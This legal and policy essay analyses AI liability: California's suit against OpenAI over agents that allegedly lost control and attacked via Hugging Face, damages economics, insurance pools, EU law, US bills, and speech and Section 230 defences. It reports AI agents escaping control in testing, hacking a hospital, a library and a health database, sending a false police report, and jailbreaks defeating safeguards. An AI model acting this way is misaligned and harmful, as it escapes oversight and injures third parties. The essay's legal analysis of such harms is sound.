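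On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for misleading the public about its testing. Governments have also brought public nuisance claims against makers of lead paint and opioids. Bonta wants an injunction, the return of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. That number may matter most for foreseeability, since a company can't call another escape a surprise after so many. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces. If so, its competitors may find it just as hard to claim surprise.

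### What a company can lose

Even a plaintiff who wins can collect only what the company has. Suppose a release carries a 0.1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million.

A company that expected to pay for all of it would spend up to $500 million to remove the risk. But if the company has $20 billion in assets and no insurance, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is

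0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million.

The threat of a lawsuit therefore justifies 4 percent of the spending that would be worthwhile for society. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size, *A* the company's assets plus any insurance, and *s* the chance that victims sue and win, then

expected harm = *p* × *H*
expected payment = *p* × *s* × min(*H*, *A*).

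The share of the harm that the company has a reason to consider is *s* × min(1, *A*/*H*), where *s* is the chance that victims win, *A* is the most the company can pay, and *H* is the harm. If *A*/*H* is 4 percent and victims win only half the time, that share is 2 percent. Once *H* exceeds *A*, the harm can grow tenfold without increasing what the company expects to pay. Weil makes the same point in *Noema* about a system that kills a million people, because any realistic award would bankrupt its developer.

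The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that when a company's assets can't cover the harm it might cause, negligence can give it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Suppose a safeguard costs $15 million and halves the risk, a gain to society of $250 million. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts the company's expected payment only from $20 million to $10 million, so the company won't install it. Under negligence, a company that installs the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so it spends $15 million to avoid an expected payment of $20 million. But this result depends on courts knowing which safeguards were reasonable, and with a technology this new they often won't.

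The gap is smaller for the richest developers. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars and could in principle pay $500 billion. A start-up's value consists mostly of hoped-for profits that would disappear after a disaster, and any company might put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. The calculation understates managers' caution because it counts only damages, and managers also care about their reputations and about avoiding prison.

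### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. His main solution is to make companies pay earlier, by adding punitive damages to smaller cases that they can afford and that reveal the same danger. His post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* says developers should expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

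In the example, ordinary damages leave $480 million of expected harm unpaid. Suppose the flaw that could cause the disaster also has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 million hospital shutdown first. In a simple version of Weil's calculation, a court would divide the unpaid amount by the chance of the smaller case:

$480 million ÷ 0.10 = $4.8 billion.

The company would pay that on top of the $100 million, and it could afford to. Its expected payments would then match the expected harm.

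Someone would have to estimate the probability of disaster, since a jury cannot observe it. If the estimate were 0.1 percent and the true figure were 0.01 percent, the award would be roughly ten times too large. Weil hopes safety researchers can improve the estimates. They might do this for a hacking ability that they can test repeatedly, but it is harder to see how they would estimate the chance that a future model escapes everyone's control.

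American law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would apply them to risks that a careful company takes. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's award in the example is 48 times. A legislature could try enacting a civil penalty instead, but a company would probably challenge that too.

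The method fails if disasters come without warning. If the hospital shutdown had only a 1 percent chance of happening first, the award would be $48 billion, which the company couldn't pay. The shutdown must be at least 2.4 percent likely for the company to be able to pay. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. The worst case would be a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage.

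### Insurance, pools and capital

A legislature could instead raise the amount that victims can collect. Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If the $20 billion company had to buy another $80 billion of cover, victims could collect up to $100 billion, and the share of the harm the company considered would rise from 4 to 20 percent. This works only if the insurer charges less for safer models, because a flat premium would give the company no reason to make its models safer.

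No insurer sells cover of that size. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance against new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Insurers have also been reducing what ordinary policies cover. Since January 2026, standard American forms for general business liability policies have let insurers exclude injuries arising from generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability. Some firms do sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out when a model performs worse than promised. These products suit ordinary business losses, such as those from a costly mistake by a customer-service chatbot.

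Insurers have good reasons for caution. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* by Douglas points to foreseeability and causation, which are hard to establish when nobody can fully explain why a model failed. The larger problem is probably that a flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now makes each plant buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all American reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more. In a serious accident, operators must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims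 need not prove negligence.

A liability pool of five AI companies, each contributing up to $20 billion, could pay victims $100 billion. It would also give each company a strong interest in how carefully the others behave. The nuclear industry, which has a similar pool, created its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and insurers rewarded good results with lower premiums. But equal sharing would weaken deterrence for smaller disasters, because a company that caused $10 billion of harm would pay only $2 billion. The company at fault should therefore pay first, and the others should pay only after its money runs out.

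The nuclear cap also shows the danger of setting a cap too low, which in effect makes the public insure the industry for free. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, perhaps ten times what the American fund holds. Many companies could also train a dangerous model without joining the pool, while far fewer could build a reactor without doing so.

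A simpler option is a minimum capital requirement. A law could require every frontier developer to hold, say, $50 billion that creditors and shareholders can't withdraw, which would cover 10 percent of the harm in the example. Regulators know how to check this because they already do it for banks. But few developers could raise the money, and a university or nonprofit never could, so the requirement would concentrate the industry in a few very large companies. Requiring parent companies to guarantee their subsidiaries' debts would cost much less and would block the easiest way to avoid liability, which is to put the risk in a subsidiary with few assets.

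### Safe harbors for audited developers

Ball would reduce liability in exchange for verifiable safety work. Under his proposal, government would license several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary. A certified developer would gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models, though not from civil-rights or consumer-protection law. The private bodies would compete, and government would oversee them to stop them from competing by lowering standards.

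The hospital would therefore lose its case if the developer held a certificate. This may be a good trade for a risk of $500 billion, since the threat of a lawsuit justified only $20 million of precaution and a demanding certificate could require far more. It looks much worse for the $80 million attack, because the developer could have paid in full and the hospital now bears the loss. As a compromise, the law could require certified developers to pay into a fund for victims, or shield them only from damages above a certain amount.

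Much depends on the certifiers, who would be paid by the companies they certify, as the evaluators in the FRONTIER Act would be. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball grants that people who want to expand liability "have a point," and asks whether small businesses with no technical expertise should bear all the risk of an AI system's errors.

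### Europe's new product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, a question on which American courts are still divided. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

A claimant must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A company cannot reduce its liability just because a third party's act contributed to harm that its product's defect also caused. The 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability,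 but the revised law doesn't.

In the hospital case, these rules would help the families more than the hospital. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the hospital group would have to rely on each country's ordinary tort law. The families would have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A court might well agree that it did if a simple trick could defeat its safeguards. The developer could reply that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive allows this defense unless a country has opted out.

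A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped the hospital bring a claim based on fault. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts presume that a company's breach of certain duties caused its AI system's output, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national rules on fault still differ across the 27 EU countries.

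### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal liability law for AI, but members of both parties have proposed one. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would create a federal claim for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, circulated a draft bill that would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

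The summer's breaches shifted attention to AI agents. Senator Hawley told a hearing on September 30 that if a company recklessly makes a product that crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that his bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal hacking penalties to both. He introduced it with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, praised the flexibility of existing tort law but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

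Representative Trahan's discussion draft of October 7 comes closer to what Ohm wanted. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, goes furthest on catastrophes. Its model state bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, without proof of a defect, but would exempt start-ups, universities and users.

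| Proposal | Standard | Effect on the hospital's claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Defective design, failure to warn, broken warranty | Settles that a model can be a product; the hospital must still prove a defect |
| Blackburn draft | Duty of care against foreseeable harm | Removes most of the dispute about duty |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Reckless design | Covers hacking directly, but recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness |
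| CLAIM Act draft | Liability despite reasonable care | Strong if the draft covers agents that a criminal directs |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | None, if two deaths and $80 million fall below the threshold |

None of the federal proposals would clearly solve the problem of limited assets, since they mostly change *s*, the chance that victims win. That is enough in the hospital case, but for a $500 billion disaster, increasing *s* from one half to one would raise the developer's share only from 2 to 4 percent. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported that Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, are preparing further liability legislation. They would do more about catastrophic risk by requiring insurance or capital than by making lawsuits slightly easier to win.

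### Lawsuits or rules set in advance

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the basic problem that training and releasing advanced AI systems creates risks for people who have no say in the decision. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung had written that tort law should mostly fill gaps until real regulation is in place.

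Liability makes better use of developers' knowledge than prescriptive rules do. A regulator who writes a testing rule must guess which safeguards work, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm can look for the cheapest effective safeguard and change it the next day. Liability also covers dangers that no legislator listed, and companies can't avoid it by staying under a training-compute threshold. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, objects that norms for AI are too new for courts to apply tort law to it yet. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) responds to this objection, which has some force against negligence, because negligence depends on knowing what reasonable care is, but much less against strict liability.

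Lawsuits are slow, which favors rules over liability. The hospital's lawsuit might take four years, by which time the developer would have replaced the model many times and the engineers who built it might work elsewhere. A U.S. court also can't enforce an order against a foreign company that publishes its model's weights and owns nothing in the United States. Competition weakens the incentive that liability gives developers to be careful. Weil concedes that when one laboratory's release leads its rivals to hurry, the law has no practical way to make that laboratory pay for the accidents that follow.

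Liability can't address harms that leave nobody to sue or nobody able to sue. Investigators might never trace an engineered pathogen to the person who released it, let alone to the model that gave the advice. A disaster could also destroy the company or the courts. A fine for releasing an untested model avoids these problems because the state can collect it before any harm occurs, while the company still has the money and the evidence still exists.

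## Speech and immunity defences in AI injury cases

A family or hospital that can prove its case under tort law may still lose. The developer can argue that making it pay damages would violate the First Amendment, and it can also claim immunity under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

### When a damages award restricts speech

The First Amendment limits only the government, but it can still apply when a family sues a company. The Supreme Court established that it can apply to private lawsuits in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded $500,000 to a city commissioner over an advertisement that criticized police treatment of civil-rights protesters and got some facts wrong. The Court reasoned that state courts had applied state law against the newspaper, and that fear of such awards can silence critics as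 effectively as a criminal law.

In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), members of a small church picketed near a Marine's funeral with signs attacking gay people and the military, and the Marine's father won millions of dollars for emotional distress. An appeals court threw out the award, and the Supreme Court agreed that the First Amendment barred it, partly because jurors asked whether a sign is "outrageous" may punish views they dislike. But in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Court allowed a suit by a campaign adviser who lost his job after two newspapers broke a promise not to name him as a source. He could sue even though printed articles had caused the harm, because the law on broken promises applies to everyone. An award is therefore most vulnerable when a jury has to find that the words themselves were wrongful.

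### A mushroom guide and a murder manual

Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability law covers physical things and not the ideas in a book, because the threat of paying for every error would discourage people from publishing. The negligence claim also failed, since a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts.

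The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. A pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass, while the guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. The court added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product. A chatbot that describes mushrooms resembles the guide, but an agent that operates other software is closer to the chart.

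In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar a claim against Paladin for aiding and abetting murder. A man had hired James Perry to kill his former wife and their son so that he could inherit the boy's legal settlement. Perry killed them and the boy's nurse in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual that Paladin sold. The victims' families sued Paladin, and the Fourth Circuit sent the case back for trial. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

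Paladin had conceded, for the purpose of seeking an early judgment, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court suggested that the First Amendment might protect a publisher that merely foresaw misuse. That protection would cover most chemistry textbooks. Intent matters so much in general-publication cases because a publisher doesn't know its readers, whereas someone who coaches a criminal in private usually knows what the advice is for.

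The detail of the instructions mattered too. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating crime only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The Fourth Circuit did not apply that test, because *Hit Man* explained step by step how to commit a murder rather than simply arguing that murder is acceptable.

*Rice* also drew on an exception for speech integral to criminal conduct. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), a union picketed a Missouri ice company to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. The company would have broken state antitrust law by agreeing. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect picketing whose immediate purpose was to bring about that crime. The same reasoning covers two people planning a robbery. But the exception applies only when there is a crime beyond the speech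 itself. Otherwise, a legislature could remove protection from any speech by outlawing it.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the developer replied that courts had long dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

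Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, which left open whether the output is protected. The company had compared its chatbot to other protected media, and according to Courthouse News, Conway answered that the question was how the chatbot resembled them, which the company had not explained. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, so it could still raise a speech defense later.

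Conway treated the app as a product for product liability claims about its defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also allowed Garcia to proceed against Google as the maker of a component. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that this theory could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for what other companies build with it.

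Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to immediately appeal a ruling like Conway's. The free-speech group FIRE supported a request for an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that developers' choices make a model's output expressive. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which binds no other judge.

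Goldman thinks the reasoning is plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech by definition and nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Lyons argues that Garcia's claim was content-based whatever she called it, since the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. Their criticism is strong against a claim that the chatbot should have answered differently, but weaker against a claim about a missing age check, which a jury can assess without reading a conversation. Goldman argued that the First Amendment forbids mandatory age checks online, but a month after the Garcia ruling the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

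### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their 16-year-old son to kill himself. OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). *Raine* is now one of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, a group of similar suits before a San Francisco court. The group began with 12 cases. The motion to combine them discussed eight, five of them over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that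 product liability law does not apply because ChatGPT is a service.

Cases about harm to other people are closer to catastrophic risk. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT about conspiracies against him, and both estates sued OpenAI. A woman widowed by the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October the widow argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company either.

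Few of the rulings so far concern who is right:

| Case | What the court decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | One judge should manage the cases together (February 2026) | Whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it caused the deaths, and any speech defense |
| Soelberg estate's federal suit | The suit can continue alongside the mother's estate's case in state court (April 2026) | All the claims themselves |
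| Suit by an alleged stalking victim | OpenAI had to keep the man's account locked temporarily and hand over his chat logs (April 2026) | Whether OpenAI owes her anything |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | OpenAI was not liable for defamation (May 2025) | How the reasoning applies to physical injury |

Only *Walters* ended in a judgment on the merits. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. As Quinn Emanuel explains, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would take the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent. The court applied ordinary defamation rules without needing new ones for AI. The reasoning about warnings would not help a developer whose model gave accurate weapons advice, because the people injured would never have seen the warning.

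Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company falsely claimed its products were safe. A speech defense is weaker here because the alleged wrong is the company's own marketing, and the First Amendment does not protect fraud. The suits also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

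### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user defames a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but not Meta. The immunity does not cover content that the company helped to create, because the law defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

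A chatbot usually composes a new answer, so plaintiffs say the developer is at least partly responsible for creating it. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the law does not protect chatbot makers, according to Reason. Developers could reply that a model only remixes other people's writing. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* argues that this defence should fail when the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it.

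Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues for immunity by comparing a model to the recommendation algorithm in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The Supreme Court called that algorithm "agnostic" about content and held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack by recommending the Islamic State's posts. But *Taamneh* concerned aiding and abetting, not Section 230, and users, not Twitter, had written the posts.

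Two rulings on March 24, 2026 by Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, show where the limit of Section 230 immunity may fall. Both concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had written some of the false text, and he refused immunity. The scammers had supplied the idea, but he wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta." Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway in June, because federal securities law barred their state claims.

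*Bouck* is one trial judge's decision on unproven allegations, so it is not strong authority. Developers may have to wait a long time for a higher court's view. In August the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a judge's decision to deny it immunity (Judge Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). A company in that position in the circuit's federal courts will usually have to finish the rest of the case before it can appeal. In Congress, Cruz blocked a bill from Hawley that would have expressly denied AI companies the immunity, Fortune (2025) reported.

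The two defenses also conflict. A developer that calls an answer its own protected speech comes close to admitting that it created the content, which would defeat immunity. Goldman suggests that Character Technologies may have relied on its users' rights for a similar reason, to avoid claiming to be the publisher.

### Weapon instructions in text

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make a biological weapon, gets past its safeguards and receives detailed, accurate instructions. He follows them, 60 people die, and their families sue the developer.

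The speech defense is strongest here because the harm came from information that a person read and used. The developer would cite *Winter* and add that it had trained the model to refuse such requests, so it lacked the intent that Paladin conceded. A federal criminal law similarly punishes someone who teaches another person to make a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that this particular person plans one.

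The families would answer that the chatbot wrote its instructions for one man rather than publishing them to the world, and that he may have said in the same conversation what he wanted them for. That looks more like private coaching than selling a book. But a model can receive a message without anyone at the company knowing about it. In *Bouck*, Seeborg rejected Meta's argument that it lacked knowledge because software screened its advertisements. Goldman objects that the judge skipped the hard question of when a machine knows something. The families would have a much better case if an employee had read an alert about the man and left his account open.

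The families could also sue over the design, for instance because the developer didn't monitor accounts or a simple trick defeated the safeguards. Conway might have let that claim proceed, while Lyons would treat it as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. Preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest, but a developer can't tell in advance from a general duty of reasonable care which answers to withhold. A statute that names a few weapons tasks and excludes published information would give the families a firmer basis to sue.

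Section 230 would probably not help the developer unless the model had simply copied out someone else's web page.

### An agent that breaks into a system

Suppose a company's agent, without being told to, breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down. Its output is mostly commands to machines, which the Second Circuit does not regard as speech, and the harm did not depend on anyone reading or believing anything. A jury would decide whether the company controlled its agent carefully, much as it would judge the maker of a driverless car that hit someone. Section 230 does not apply either, because the hospital is not suing over anything the company published.

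The company might have a stronger speech defence where an agent causes harm by writing to people. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four groups against five AI developers, alleges that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The false report consisted of words that a person had to read, but a human who knowingly sent one could hardly claim First Amendment protection, because the government can punish lies that mislead the police.

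It is less clear how the exception for speech integral to crime would apply if no human intended the lie, since there may then be no crime. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit held in the summer of 2026 that under federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing", so courts must still decide which person. The hospital would not need the exception, because its negligence claim concerns commands that are not speech.

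### Stolen weights

In the last case, a company leaves a model's weights on a poorly secured server. A gang copies them, removes the safeguards and uses the model to plan an attack that kills dozens of people. The victims' families sue the company for careless security.

The company would have almost no speech defense, even if a court accepted that weights are speech. The jury would look at passwords, encryption and staff access, as it would if the gang had stolen customer records. An award would penalize the company for failing to keep a file private, without restricting what it could say or publish. The harm might still come through words, since the stolen model may have given the gang written advice, but the harm in *Cohen* also came through words. Section 230 would not apply because the company published nothing. The company would have to rely on ordinary tort defenses, such as arguing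 that the gang's crime was a superseding cause.

If the company had deliberately published the same weights, the families would have to challenge its decision to publish. The company could then argue, as Bernstein did about his encryption program, that publishing was speech.

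## Limits on who may act and why: authority, preemption and retaliation

A rule on testing or securing model weights may fail in court even if it doesn't burden speech. The agency that issued it may have lacked the authority, Congress may have overridden the state that passed it, or officials may have used it to punish a company for criticizing them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised the issue of retaliation in two federal courts in 2026, and they reached opposite results.

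### Agencies need a statute

Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so an agency that wants to act must rely on a statute written for something else. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made this much harder.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan to cut emissions by shifting electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The agency had relied on a statute that let it choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of vague words. A year later the Court used this rule, known as the major questions doctrine, to block President Biden's cancellation of about $430 billion in student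 debt.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller questions too. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act would with its rules on corrective action.

Courts often defer more to officials on national security, but within limits. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the emergency sanctions law, IEEPA, did not authorize tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, so how far it applies to national security is unsettled. Still, the decision weakens the case for basing a licensing system on emergency powers.

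| Instrument | Existing federal authority | What Congress would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Strong, under export law | Clear power over remote use of chips |
| Licensing | None that is clear | A licensing statute |
| Withdrawal of a hosted model | Weak, because export law fits remote access badly | A power to suspend a model, with a defined trigger |
| Testing | Agencies may test models that companies volunteer | A duty to submit models |
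| Reports on training runs | Disputed; Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 | A duty to report |
| Penalties for false safety claims | Strong, under the law on deceptive business practices | Little |
| Liability | Not needed, since state courts already apply tort law | A statute only to change the standard or require insurance |

The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defense, which gives a reporting rule some support. The Act would be a very weak basis for requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model.

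### Notice and a chance to answer

An agency with clear statutory authority must still follow a fair procedure, because the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property without due process. To decide how much procedure is required, courts weigh what a company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is without more procedure, and how much the extra procedure would burden the government.

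National security does not remove this duty. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favor by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, relied on two decisions by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Ralls* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The appeals court held that officials should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. In August 2026 it applied a similar rule to Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company." But it left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered, so a company can win on procedure and get no immediate relief.

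The government may act first and hold a hearing afterwards if it has a specific reason for urgency, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money. A model that was breaking into hospital networks would surely qualify. The jailbreak behind the June order against Anthropic's models is a harder case, because a short hearing would have let the company show that weaker models could find the same flaws.

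### Federal preemption of state laws

State legislatures have general authority over health and safety, so they don't need a specific grant of power. But Congress can displace, or preempt, their laws, either expressly or by passing a federal law that conflicts with them.

A president alone cannot preempt state law, so President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 worked indirectly. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light regulation. It also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them, and called for a draft federal law that would override them.

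In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would not work against SB 53, which does not concern discrimination. The December order suggested another argument, that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument difficult to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork came from other states. Like the pork law, SB 53 does not favor local companies, and several of the developers it covers are Californian.

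Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. Trahan's office said that California's training-data law would be preempted. The frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The line between development and deployment is also unclear because a safety framework covers both, so courts might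 have had to decide clause by clause which parts of California's SB 53 were displaced.

The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's law effectively applies everywhere. The federal government also has classified information about threats that states lack. But Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. He argued that states have been the backstop for two decades while Congress stalled.

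Carson's argument seems more convincing for disclosure laws, because the three state laws are so similar that complying with all of them costs little more than complying with one. The case for a single national rule would be much stronger if states began to license models or order shutdowns, since a company can't easily withdraw a model in California and keep training it for everyone else.

Congress has been moving away from broad preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, as revised in November 2026, and the two other serious bills before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. When Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, preemption will probably advance only in exchange for binding federal standards. But President Trump can veto a bill, and most bills need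 60 votes in the Senate. The state laws may therefore remain in force through 2027 because neither side can pass its alternative.

### Retaliation and coercion

An official with clear authority can still break the law by using it for a forbidden reason. A county can stop hiring a trash hauler for many reasons, but the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that it generally can't drop him for criticizing the commissioners.

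To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, but proving that it could have is not enough. When the government acts as a customer, courts also weigh its interest in running its operations well against the contractor's right to speak.

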